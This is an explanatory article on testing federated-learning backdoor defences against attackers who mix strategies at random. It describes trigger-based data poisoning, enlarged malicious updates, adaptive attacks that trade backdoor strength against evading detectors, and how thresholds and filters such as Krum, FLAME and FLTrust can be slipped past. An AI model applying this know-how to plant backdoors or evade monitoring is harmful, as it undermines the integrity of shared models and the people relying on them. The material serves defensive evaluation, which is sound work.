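# Testing backdoor defences against attackers who use different strategies at random

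## Federated learning, backdoors and the defences against them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate owners without requiring them to share that data. Each participant, or client, may be a phone, a bank or a hospital. Clients train the model on their own data and send only the results to a central server, which merges them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for data such as typed messages and personal photos, which are useful for training but too private to collect. Google later used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also lists credit-risk prediction at WeBank and a drug-discovery project involving more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

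Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls some of the clients can therefore plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. They have mostly tested them against malicious clients that all behave alike, although those in a real attack may behave differently from one another.

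### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks $K$ clients at random and sends them the current global model, whose parameters form a long list of numbers $w_t$. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data for a few passes. It then returns its update $\Delta_i$, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model:

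$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i$$

This is federated averaging with equal weights. McMahan and colleagues originally weighted each client by the number of training examples it held. Security researchers usually drop the weights because a malicious client can lie about that number to gain influence, as Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME*. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, divides the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset among 100 clients and draws ten per round. For its word-prediction task, it draws 100 of 83,293 clients per round.

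Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted sum of the updates, including an equally weighted average, can tolerate even one malicious client. A client that knows what the others will send can always choose an update that sets the sum to any value it wants.

### How a backdoor gets in

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical backdoor attack. The model sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The trigger is a red 3×3-pixel square in the lower right corner, and the target label is "automobile". Each malicious client adds the square to 30% of its images, labels those images as automobiles and trains on the whole set. If the attack works, the global model still classifies a frog correctly, but classifies the same frog with a red square as an automobile.

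In that example the client runs the normal training procedure on poisoned data. A client can also manipulate the update itself, by changing how it trains or by altering the parameters before it sends them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this second method, and research on backdoors in federated learning largely starts with that paper. Its triggers included natural features of a scene, such as a racing stripe that made the model classify a car as a bird. Averaging normally dilutes one client's poisoned update among many honest ones, but the client can overcome this by enlarging its update. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight malicious ones were enough to make the backdoor work half the time, whereas an attacker using only poisoned data needed 400.

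*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported less alarming results. On digits handwritten by 3,383 people, the attack's success depended largely on the malicious share, the fraction of clients that the attacker controls, and dropped off when that share fell below 1%. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, in which honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker was targeting, so honest training kept correcting the model.

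Evaluators need two measures to describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Evaluators leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, as Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) do in *SoK*, their review of distributed backdoors, because the attacker's chosen output is the correct one for those inputs. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Abacha and colleagues attacked plain averaging on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients out of twenty, main-task accuracy was 90.25% and the attack success rate was 99.77%. Main-task accuracy would have revealed an untargeted attack, which lowers accuracy in general and plants no backdoor, but it did not reveal this backdoor.

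Defences that try to identify malicious clients need two more measures. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it rejects. Papers do not always compute these over the same rounds. Dao and colleagues take recall from rounds that contain malicious clients and the false positive rate from rounds that contain none, while Abacha and colleagues report both from runs under attack, so the two papers' false positive rates are not directly comparable.

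### What the defences look at

The simplest family of defences, clipping and noise, relies only on the length of an update, meaning its overall size as a vector. The server shrinks any update longer than a set bound and then adds a little random noise, without trying to identify who is malicious. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, and a bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

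Median and trimmed mean combine the values that clients send one parameter at a time. For the median, the server takes the middle value. For the trimmed mean, it discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved error bounds for both methods in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

Krum, the method of Blanchard and colleagues, looks at distances between whole updates. Suppose the server receives $n$ updates and at most $f$ of them are malicious. Krum gives update $i$ the score

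$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. The server keeps the update with the lowest score, the one with the closest neighbours, and throws the others away. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them. Practitioners tend to prefer it, although it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one.

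A clustering filter groups the updates by similarity, usually by the angle between them, and keeps the largest group. FLAME, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, applies such a filter, then clips the remaining updates and adds noise.

The last family of defences checks clients against trusted reference data. In FLTrust, the server computes a reference update from a small clean dataset, which had fewer than 100 examples in some tests. It weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference update, with a weight of zero if the similarity is negative, and rescales every client's update to the length of the reference update.

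These defences normally need a server that can see each update individually. Lian and colleagues note that secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, prevents this. Anyone who uses it for privacy has far fewer defences to choose from.

Since the families look at different things, they fail against different attacks. Dao and colleagues ran the same fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 in two ways. In one, malicious clients attacked whenever the server happened to draw them and did not enlarge their updates. In the other, all of them attacked in a single round with enlarged updates. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

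| Defence | Repeated attack, normal size | One round, enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |

Trimmed mean is nearly perfect in the right-hand column but worse than no defence in the left. Krum shows the reverse pattern. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum gives good scores to updates with near neighbours.

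### The honest majority, and why honest clients look suspicious

The server can compare clients' updates to find unusual ones, but this doesn't show which are malicious. Most defences therefore assume that a majority of clients are honest, and treat whatever most clients agree on as honest. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition as $m \le \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, where $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Krum has a slightly stricter condition, $2m+2<n$, so with 20 clients it allows at most eight malicious ones, one fewer than the majority condition.

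FLTrust does not need a majority of clients to be honest, because the server uses its own clean data as the standard. Cao and colleagues report that it kept the error rate on handwritten digits at 4% with 60% of clients malicious, although that test used an untargeted attack. Dao and colleagues object that a server holding such data contradicts the privacy guarantee that justifies federated learning. The data must also resemble what the clients hold.

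An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round. Sun and colleagues observe that when clients are selected at random, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten are drawn each round, malicious clients make up at least half the draw in about one round in forty. The assumption of an honest majority would then fail in about seven or eight of 300 rounds.

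Differences between honest clients also make defence difficult. In federated learning the data are normally non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. One person's phone, for example, holds that person's photos and turns of phrase. McMahan and colleagues treated this variation as a defining property of the setting. Honest updates therefore differ too, and a client with rare data sends an update that lies far from the rest, just as a malicious client might. Krum's proof assumes that all honest updates come from one distribution, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected in 2018 that this is plainly false of federated learning. Trusted data, which FLTrust relies on, does not remove the problem. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) found in tests on network intrusion data that FLTrust was less accurate and less stable than a rival method when the clients'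 data differed strongly.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, a detector that rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates in tests on non-IID data. The rejections were unevenly distributed, and the five worst-affected clients lost between 82% and 93% of their updates. Main-task accuracy stayed near 96% throughout, so accuracy alone did not reveal that the server was ignoring a few honest participants almost completely.

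Some false alarms have causes other than uneven data. In the tests of Abacha and colleagues, FLAME rejected between 31% and 32% of honest clients on all four datasets and under all three attacks. If the data caused these rejections, the rate should change with the dataset. Sixteen of the twenty clients were honest, so a filter that kept eleven updates, the smallest possible majority, would reject five honest clients, or 31%, if all eleven updates came from honest clients. The rejection rate probably depends more on how many updates the filter keeps than on how suspicious they look. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% under plain averaging to about 83% under FLAME, though the noise that FLAME adds will have contributed to the drop.

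### Attackers who differ

A defence's score depends on the attack and the set-up as well as on the defence itself. On CIFAR-10, Abacha and colleagues measured a recall of at least 99.8% for FLAME. Dao and colleagues measured 11.5% against a fixed trigger, with an attack success rate of 84.2%. Both used the same type of network and the same method for making the data uneven. But Abacha and colleagues had four malicious clients among twenty in every round, while Dao and colleagues had an average of one among ten, which appeared at random and attacked only after the model had finished its main training.

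Both teams nevertheless tested each of their attacks in a separate run, so all the malicious clients in a run used the same method. We cannot predict from the table above what Krum would do if only half the malicious clients enlarged their updates.

Malicious clients that behave differently from one another could be easier or harder to defend against. They may no longer form the tight group that misleads Krum, and each backdoor then has fewer clients pushing it. But they may also be harder to detect, since a threshold set for one kind of attack can be wrong for another, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose the mix of attacks accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues identified one such failure in 2021. If a filter always sorts updates into a fixed number of clusters, an attacker who plants at least that many different backdoors at once can probably get one of them into the same cluster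 as the honest clients. They therefore designed FLAME to choose the number of clusters afresh each round. For most other defences, it is an open question whether tuning them on attackers who all do the same thing leaves them effective when each attacker may do something different or behave honestly for a while.

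## Describing a mixed population of attackers

If every malicious client uses the same attack, an evaluator can describe the attackers in one sentence, such as "nine of the twenty clients poison 10% of their images with a red-square trigger." A mixed population needs a fuller description, because the server can receive very different sets of updates in two tests that have the same attacks and the same share of malicious clients. The evaluator has to state the list of strategies, the probability of each, and the rule by which clients draw from the list.

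### The list, the probabilities and the draw

The list of strategies is $S=\{s_0,s_1,\dots,s_k\}$, with probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_k$ that add up to one. Each of $s_1$ to $s_k$ is a complete attack, including its settings. The null strategy is $s_0$, in which the client trains honestly on its own data and sends the result.

Real attackers may hold back some of their clients, or all of them for a while, and the null strategy represents both cases. One precedent is *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025), which has malicious clients return to honest training after a fixed attack period to test how long the backdoor outlasts the attack. Unlike an absent client, a client that plays the null strategy submits an honest update, which dilutes the backdoor and adds to the honest majority that relative detectors (those that judge each client against the others) depend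 on.

Null clients also complicate scoring. Suppose a quarter of the attacker-controlled clients send honest updates in a round, and a detector rejects every attack and accepts every honest update. If the evaluator counts all updates from attacker-controlled clients as malicious, this perfect detector has a recall of 75%. It makes more sense to label updates than clients. A null client's update then counts as honest for that round, and rejecting it counts as a false positive.

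Clients can draw a strategy once, at the start, and keep it for the whole run, or they can draw again each round, so that a client may attack in one round and train honestly in the next. The choice matters most for defences that keep a record of each client, because a client that changes strategy every round gives them a different history from one that never does. FLDetector is one such defence. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) describes it as predicting each client's next update from past updates and looking for large errors.

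The draws can also be independent, so that no client's choice affects another's, or coordinated across the group. Coordinated draws can be made, for example, by applying one draw to every client or by fixing in advance how many clients use each attack. Independent and coordinated draws can give each client the same probability of using each attack and still produce very different mixes of attacks across the group.

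### Notation for the whole group

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, needed a notation for mixed attacks in order to build a game-theoretic defence against them, and it suits evaluators too. Each malicious client $i$ has a triple $(\omega_1,\omega_2,\omega_3)_i$. The first element is its objective, either untargeted or targeted (backdoors are targeted). The second is its method, meaning the algorithm that produces the malicious update. The third is its configuration, which covers numerical settings, the trigger, the target label and what the attacker knows about the system. With $M$ malicious clients, the joint attack type lists all the triples:

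$$\xi=\{(\omega_1,\omega_2,\omega_3)_i\}_{i=1}^{M}$$

Li and colleagues write $\Xi$ for the set of joint attack types that the defender knows about, and $Q$ for a probability distribution over that set. They accept that a real attack may fall outside $\Xi$. They suggest that one way to choose $Q$ is to use each attack's frequency among previously reported attacks. This is convenient, but those frequencies probably reflect what researchers like to publish more than what attackers do.

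The notation needs one addition. The list of attacks on which they trained their defence includes an entry "NA", evidently no attack, since the attack success rate under plain averaging was then 10%, or chance level for ten classes. But that entry describes a whole run. To let individual clients hold back, the evaluator has to allow "null" as a value of the triple. If the clients then draw independently, the probability of a joint attack type is a product,

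$$Q(\xi)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}p_{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the strategy of client $i$. For coordinated draws this formula fails, and the evaluator has to specify $Q$ directly.

The composition gives only the number of malicious clients using each strategy. This is enough when all clients hold similar data and take part in every round, because swapping two clients' strategies then makes no important difference. With non-IID data, it matters which client uses which strategy, so the evaluator should record the full joint attack type.

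Even the number of attackers can be reported inconsistently. Li and colleagues write in their main text that ten of the 100 clients carry out an untargeted attack, but in their appendix they give the number as twenty. They usually use five backdoor clients, so a reader cannot tell whether the untargeted attackers outnumbered the backdoor clients by two to one or four to one when the two attacks ran together.

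### Method, settings, trigger and timing

Malicious clients can differ in four respects, and an evaluator should say which of them vary in a given test.

Attackers differ most obviously in method. One client may poison its data and train normally while another alters its parameters directly, or some clients may plant a backdoor while others mount an untargeted attack. In the second case, the evaluator has to measure both attack success rate and main-task accuracy.

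Clients that use the same method can still differ in their settings, such as the fraction of their data they poison or the number of passes they make over it. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) compares the settings in 15 papers on backdoor attacks. Malicious clients made between one and 15 passes over their data per round. Honest clients made between one and five, and nearly always two. Honest clients normally share their settings, because the server sets them. When Lachnit and Karame let each client choose its settings at random, the model failed to train properly in four of six cases. A test should therefore vary settings only among the malicious clients.

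Attackers can also differ in their triggers and target labels. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey and benchmark, describes a shift from backdoor attacks by clients that train separately to distributed attacks, in which clients work together. In a typical distributed attack, each malicious client trains with one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. These clients differ from one another, but they all push the model towards the same backdoor. *Dynamic backdoor attacks against federated learning* (2020) gave each of six malicious clients, out of 100 in total, its own initial pattern. If clients plant separate backdoors, testers need to measure the attack success rate of each one.

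Timing covers which rounds a client attacks in and how it comes to take part in them. Eight of the 15 papers that Lachnit and Karame examined fix a pool of malicious clients. In the other seven, a malicious client appears at a fixed frequency, such as every round or every tenth round. If only one malicious client takes part at a time, different strategies can only appear in different rounds. The attack period ranged from a single round to the whole of training. Neves distinguishes persistent attacks, with at least one malicious client in every round of the attack period, from random ones, in which malicious clients attack whenever the server selects them. Neves starts the attack late because honest updates are large early in training and tend to overwrite a backdoor.

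### Independent and colluding attackers

Clients that draw their strategies independently may still share information while they attack, so the evaluator has to describe collusion separately. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, give a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{K}_i$ be everything that malicious client $i$ knows when it makes its update, and let $\mathcal{P}_i$ be what it already knew before the round. The clients are non-colluding if, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

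$$(\mathcal{K}_i-\mathcal{P}_i)\cap(\mathcal{K}_j-\mathcal{P}_j)=\varnothing$$

In words, no two of them have learned any of the same private information during the round. The information has to be private because the server sends the new global model to every participant, and the formula would otherwise make them all colluders.

Under this definition, phones infected with the same malware count as non-colluding even though they run the same code for the same purpose, because they had the code beforehand. If that code picked a strategy at random from a list, the phones would form a mixed population with independent draws without exchanging messages. Colluding clients can also agree on an exact mix of strategies, or change it when an attack stops working.

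Mouri and colleagues consider independent attackers a more realistic threat than coordinated ones. To control 20% of a system with a million participants, coordinated attackers would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact, and firewalls might detect the traffic. Their own attack is untargeted, but the argument about communication applies equally to backdoors. The argument is weaker where one person can run many clients. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, count simulated clients among Sybil attacks, which they define as attacks in which several clients work together. Simulated clients on one machine can coordinate with almost no effort, although, as Mouri and colleagues point out, they have to get past any checks on who may join.

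An evaluation can reasonably include both independent draws, which show how a defence performs on average over many mixtures, and a colluding attacker, who would look for the mixture that the defence handles worst.

### An example with nine malicious clients

In this example, twenty clients participate in every round, and nine of them are malicious. Krauß and Dmitrienko use these numbers because nine is the most that an honest majority allows. Each malicious client independently draws one of three attacks or the null strategy, each with a probability of one quarter.

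On average $9\times\tfrac34=6.75$ clients attack. All nine attack with probability $(3/4)^9$, or about 7.5%. The full distribution is:

| Clients attacking | Probability |
|---|---|
| 9 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 22.5% |
| 7 | 30.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 11.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 4.9% |

The number of possible compositions is the number of ways to divide nine interchangeable clients among four strategies:

$$\binom{9+4-1}{4-1}=\binom{12}{3}=220$$

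The possible compositions are far from equally likely. In the four most common, each with a probability of 2.9%, three clients share one strategy and two clients use each of the others. All nine clients choose the same attack about once in 87,000 draws. Random drawing will therefore practically never produce the standard test, with nine identical attackers, and an evaluator who wants it for comparison has to run it separately. In about 22% of draws, at least one of the three attacks does not appear.

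Comparing the two kinds of test directly would be misleading, because an average of about 34% of all clients attack in the mixed test, compared with 45% in the standard one. If the three attacks use different backdoors, an average of 2.25 clients plant each one, instead of nine. These differences alone would probably lower the attack success rate, even if the defence were no better at handling a mixture.

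Krum's limit is eight attackers among twenty clients, and Fenaux and colleagues stay within it in their own tests. Nine identical attackers exceed that limit, but in the mixed test the number of attackers stays within it in 92.5% of draws. Krum could therefore do better in the mixed test simply because fewer clients attack.

To isolate the effect of mixing, the evaluator has to hold the number of clients that attack constant. If a mixed run has two clients on each of two attacks, three on the third and two holding back, one fair comparison is a run in which seven clients use a single attack and two hold back. To measure how much one attack achieves without the others, the evaluator can keep only the two or three clients that use it and replace the rest of the nine with honest clients. The evaluator can also set the probability of the null strategy to zero, so that all nine clients attack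 in one of 55 compositions, and study holding back in a separate test.

The number of runs the evaluator needs depends on whether clients draw their strategies once per run or afresh each round. Over 100 rounds, the nine clients send an average of 675 malicious updates under either rule. If each client draws only once, the total has a standard deviation of about 130 from run to run, because an unusual draw lasts for the whole run. If they draw afresh each round, the standard deviation is only about 13, and all nine attack in seven or eight of the 100 rounds. A single run in which each client draws once tests just one of the 220 compositions, so it provides little evidence about the mixture as a whole.

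Each round contains even fewer different attacks when the server selects only some of the clients. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, ten selected per round and the same four strategies, only about 35% of rounds include two or more different attacks. In the other 65%, a detector that examines each round separately has at most one kind of attack to detect.

### Choosing attacks that leave different traces

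The evaluator should choose attacks that show up in different measurements: the length of the update, its direction, a few individual parameters, or one layer of the network. If three attacks have different names but all change an update's direction in the same way, a detector that measures direction is in effect being tested against only one attack.

The experiments of Krauß and Dmitrienko give some idea of which attacks leave which traces. They measured, among other things, the distance and angle between each client's model and the global model and the largest change to any single parameter, for the whole network and layer by layer. Their pixel-pattern backdoor was not visible in the length of the update, so clipping, which limits length, made almost no difference to the attack success rate (42.8% with clipping and 42.9% without). A clean-label backdoor, in which the poisoned images keep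 their correct labels, was visible in distance and angle. A semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene, was visible in the largest single change. Flipping the labels of a class produced extreme values in the last layer.

These traces come from one set-up and may differ with other data or settings. An evaluator can check this by running each candidate attack alone and recording the same measurements for malicious and honest clients. An attack adds something to the list if it falls outside the honest range on a measurement where the other attacks fall within it, or the reverse.

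Attacks that are easy to catch can make overall recall misleading. In the same experiments, a simple clustering filter classified every client correctly when the malicious ones reversed the sign of their updates, a crude untargeted attack, but only 10% of clients correctly against the pixel-pattern backdoor. In a mixture of these two attacks, overall recall would depend largely on how many clients happened to choose the crude one. Reporting recall separately for each strategy avoids this.

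### What an adaptive attacker knows and gives up

At least one strategy on the list should be adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the defence and shapes the attack to get past it. The word "adaptive" alone tells a reader little. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, found no common definition in the literature on defences that filter updates. Many papers tested weak adaptive attackers, gave no details of the method or left out adaptive attackers.

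Definitions of an adaptive attacker differ first in what the attacker knows. Krauß and Dmitrienko assume it knows the code running on the server, including the defence. Lachnit and Karame's adaptive attackers do not know how the server combines updates. They see only the training settings that the server sends to everyone, and adjust their own settings in response. These attackers are much weaker, and would not count as adaptive in the sense used here. Li and colleagues define adaptive attacks by behaviour. A non-adaptive attack follows a fixed rule whatever happens in training, an adaptive one reacts to the current global model, and an optimal adaptive one is the best response to the defence in place.

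An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by listing what the attacker can see. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues offer a useful baseline, in which an attacker who owns a client has the global model and that client's own trained model and data. The evaluator should state any additional assumptions, such as access to other clients' data, the updates of honest clients or the detector's exact threshold.

The attacker also faces a trade-off, which the usual approach, going back to Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2018, expresses as a loss function with two terms. (A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make small.) In the version of Krauß and Dmitrienko, and with the labels simplified, it reads:

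$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{evade}}$$

The first term is small when the model does well on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's output on triggered ones. The second is small when the update looks normal to the defence. The weight $\alpha$, between zero and one, balances the two terms. A high value favours a strong backdoor that is easier to detect, while a low value favours an inconspicuous update that may achieve little. Under a good defence, no value of $\alpha$ produces a backdoor that is both strong and hard to detect.

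The evaluator has to find the best value by trial and error, and Krauß and colleagues object that this takes many experiments and may still not produce a satisfactory attack. A defence can therefore appear robust because the evaluator stopped searching too soon, so the evaluator should report which values they tried. The same applies when a defence checks several measurements, since an attacker who adapts to only one of them tests the others only weakly.

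An attacker who controls a mixed population can also adapt by changing the mixture. If the attacker knows that a detector misses one attack, they can assign that attack to more clients or use the other attacks as a distraction. Giving each attack equal probability is a neutral starting point for a test, but an attacker who knows the defence would have little reason to do so.

### Checking that each attack works alone

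Before mixing attacks, the evaluator should run each one by itself with no defence. Otherwise a low attack success rate may only mean that the attack never worked.

In published tests, some backdoor attacks fail even without a defence. Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful if its success rate in the global model exceeds 60%. In their default setting, with nine of twenty clients malicious and 10% of those clients' data poisoned, the pixel-pattern backdoor reached only 42.94% under plain averaging. It reached 61.96% when they raised the poisoned share to 30%. The last column shows that none of the six backdoors in their main comparison exceeded 60% without a defence, and the other columns help to explain why. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

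| Backdoor | Malicious clients' own models (mean) | Average of the nine malicious models | Average of all twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 85.1 | 83.0 | 42.9 |
| Clean-label | 75.5 | 81.8 | 38.9 |
| Semantic | 80.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Edge-case (rare inputs) | 19.3 | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Label flipping | 74.2 | 71.2 | 49.2 |
| Pervasive (blended into the image) | 97.3 | 99.8 | 3.6 |

The edge-case and pervasive backdoors both fail in the global model, but for different reasons. The edge-case attack hardly works even in the malicious clients' own models, although Krauß and Dmitrienko had already raised its share of poisoned data to 30%. The pervasive attack works almost perfectly in those models but disappears when the server averages in eleven honest ones. A near-zero success rate for either attack under a defence would therefore not show that the defence works.

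An attack that fails without a defence can still succeed under one. The same pixel-pattern backdoor had a success rate of 42.94% under plain averaging, 83.53% under Krum and 79.17% under FLAME. Krum keeps a single update, and if that update is malicious, no honest updates dilute the backdoor. A high success rate under a defence is therefore informative even if the attack failed without one, but a low rate is informative only if the attack worked without one.

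An attack that worked in its original paper still needs this check, because the honest clients' settings affect the result. A3FL, for example, is an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger during training. In its published set-up, the honest clients' learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, drops sharply just as the attack begins. When Lachnit and Karame held the rate constant, the attack success rate after the attack had ended fell by about 42%, and main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

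The effect varies from one attack to another. Raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest success rate of A3FL by about 4 percentage points. The same change lowered the highest success rate of Chameleon, an attack designed to make backdoors last longer, by about 52 points. Two attacks that look equally strong under one set of honest settings may differ greatly in strength under another, so every attack in a mixture should pass the check under the settings of the mixed test.

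Each attack should also pass this test with the number of clients it will have in the mixture. In the example above, each attack has two or three clients on average, and an attack that barely works with nine will probably fail with two. The evaluator can run each attack alone with nine clients and again with two or three, replacing the others with honest clients. If an attack works only with nine, its failure in the mixture is not evidence that the defence works.

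## Setting a detection threshold, and what a mixture does to it

A detector scores each update and rejects any that score above a threshold. Someone has to set the threshold before training starts, and usually does so with one attack in mind, or none. How well it works against mixed attackers depends largely on whether the detector scores each client on its own or compares clients with one another.

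### Two ways to calibrate

One way to calibrate a threshold is to choose a tolerated false positive rate, such as 5%. The evaluator collects scores from honest clients, sets the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it, and then keeps it fixed. This requires no knowledge of the attack. Statisticians call it the Neyman–Pearson approach, which maximizes recall while capping the false positive rate.

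The obvious way to do this often fails. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 calibrations in which the threshold let exactly the tolerated 5% of the sample through as false alarms. In about half of them the true rate was above 5%, because a sample is about as likely to understate the rate as to overstate it. Their remedy is to sort $n$ held-out honest scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds the tolerated rate $\alpha$ is then at most

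$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

and the evaluator picks the smallest $k$ that makes this acceptably small. To be 95% sure of a false positive rate below 5%, the evaluator needs at least 59 honest scores, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest of them. Twenty honest clients produce that many in three rounds. But the formula assumes independent scores, and a client with unusual data will tend to score high every time, so three rounds are probably too few.

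The scores also have to come from clients that are actually honest. *GShield* (2025), a defence against data poisoning, assumes that the first rounds contain no attackers and uses those rounds to learn what honest updates look like. Malicious clients that attack in those rounds contaminate the baseline. If they play the null strategy until calibration ends, the baseline is clean but may not stay accurate. For example, honest updates are larger early in training, so a limit on their length that suits the first rounds may be too loose later.

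The other way to calibrate is to run a known attack and choose the threshold that best separates malicious clients from honest ones. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this for their defence CustodianFL in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*. CustodianFL measures the distance between each client's model and the previous global model, and rejects clients whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean. They tested six values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3, with four of ten clients malicious. The lowest value worked best, and they used it in later experiments.

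Some defences have no visible threshold but still need a number from the defender. Krum and trimmed mean, for instance, need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, add that a defence can depend on assumptions about the attack even if it requires no information about it. A limit on the length of updates, for example, works only if attackers change the length.

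### Recall when the detector scores clients separately

Suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Honest clients have an average score of 0, and so do malicious clients that play the null strategy. Malicious clients that play strategy A average 4, and those that play strategy B average 1.5. The detector rejects any score above 2.

Both methods of calibration can lead to this threshold. It gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, which many defenders would tolerate. It is also halfway between 0 and 4, so it gives the highest accuracy against strategy A when honest and malicious clients are equally numerous. (With eleven honest clients and nine malicious ones, the best value is 2.05.)

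The detector's recall is 97.7% on strategy A and 30.9% on strategy B. An evaluator who tested only strategy A would report nearly perfect recall, even though the detector misses more than two thirds of the updates from strategy B.

To find recall on a mixture, let $R_s$ be the probability that the detector rejects an update made with strategy $s$. Null updates count as honest, so the evaluator leaves them out and rescales the remaining probabilities to $q_s=p_s/(1-p_0)$. By the law of total probability,

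$$R_{\text{mix}}=\sum_{s\neq s_0} q_s R_s$$

Recall on the mixture is therefore the average of the recalls on the individual strategies, weighted by how often attackers use each one:

| Share of attacks using A | Share using B | Recall on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 97.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 64.3% |
| 25% | 75% | 47.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 30.9% |

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so no mixture gives a lower expected recall than the worst single strategy. For a fixed-score detector, an evaluator can measure recall on each strategy separately and use the results to calculate expected recall for any mixture, provided each strategy's scores keep the same distribution. The result holds whether clients draw their strategies independently or together, although coordinated draws make recall vary more from round to round.

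Recalibrating against strategy B would lower the threshold to 0.75. Recall on B would rise to 77.3%, but the detector would also reject 22.7% of honest updates, ten times as many as before. If the defender can accept a false positive rate of at most 2.3%, the best threshold against either strategy is still 2. Both strategies raise the score, so the best rule against each is to reject the highest scores, and that limit sets the threshold. Calibrating on honest clients therefore gives the same threshold for any mixture of the two, whereas the threshold that maximises accuracy depends on which attack the evaluator used.

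### Attacks that show up in different measurements

The defender has a harder choice when attacks leave different traces. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it allows only one distribution of the data and composite if it allows several. The hypothesis that a client is attacking is composite when attackers have more than one strategy.

One solution is to weight each possible attack and find the rule with the highest weighted average recall. Statisticians call recall "power", so they call this criterion weighted average power. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) describes it as a way to turn a composite alternative into a simple one. Using this criterion amounts to tuning a detector on a mixture with known probabilities, but a defender rarely knows them.

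The cautious alternative is to choose the rule whose worst result is the least bad. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a review of this approach, explains that the best such rule is an ordinary likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The defender builds the test for the least favourable distributions, which are the pair of honest and malicious distributions that make detection hardest. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026), a finance paper, derives the corresponding result for a finite list of alternatives. In the notation used here, with $d$ standing for any detector within the tolerated false positive rate, it is

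$$\max_{d}\,\min_{s}\,R_s(d)=\min_{q}\,\max_{d}\,\sum_{s} q_s R_s(d)$$

On the left, the defender picks a detector and the attacker responds with the strategy that detector handles worst. On the right, the attacker picks a mixture of strategies and the defender responds with the best detector for it. The two values are equal, so a defender who wants the best guarantee can find the hardest mixture and tune the detector to it.

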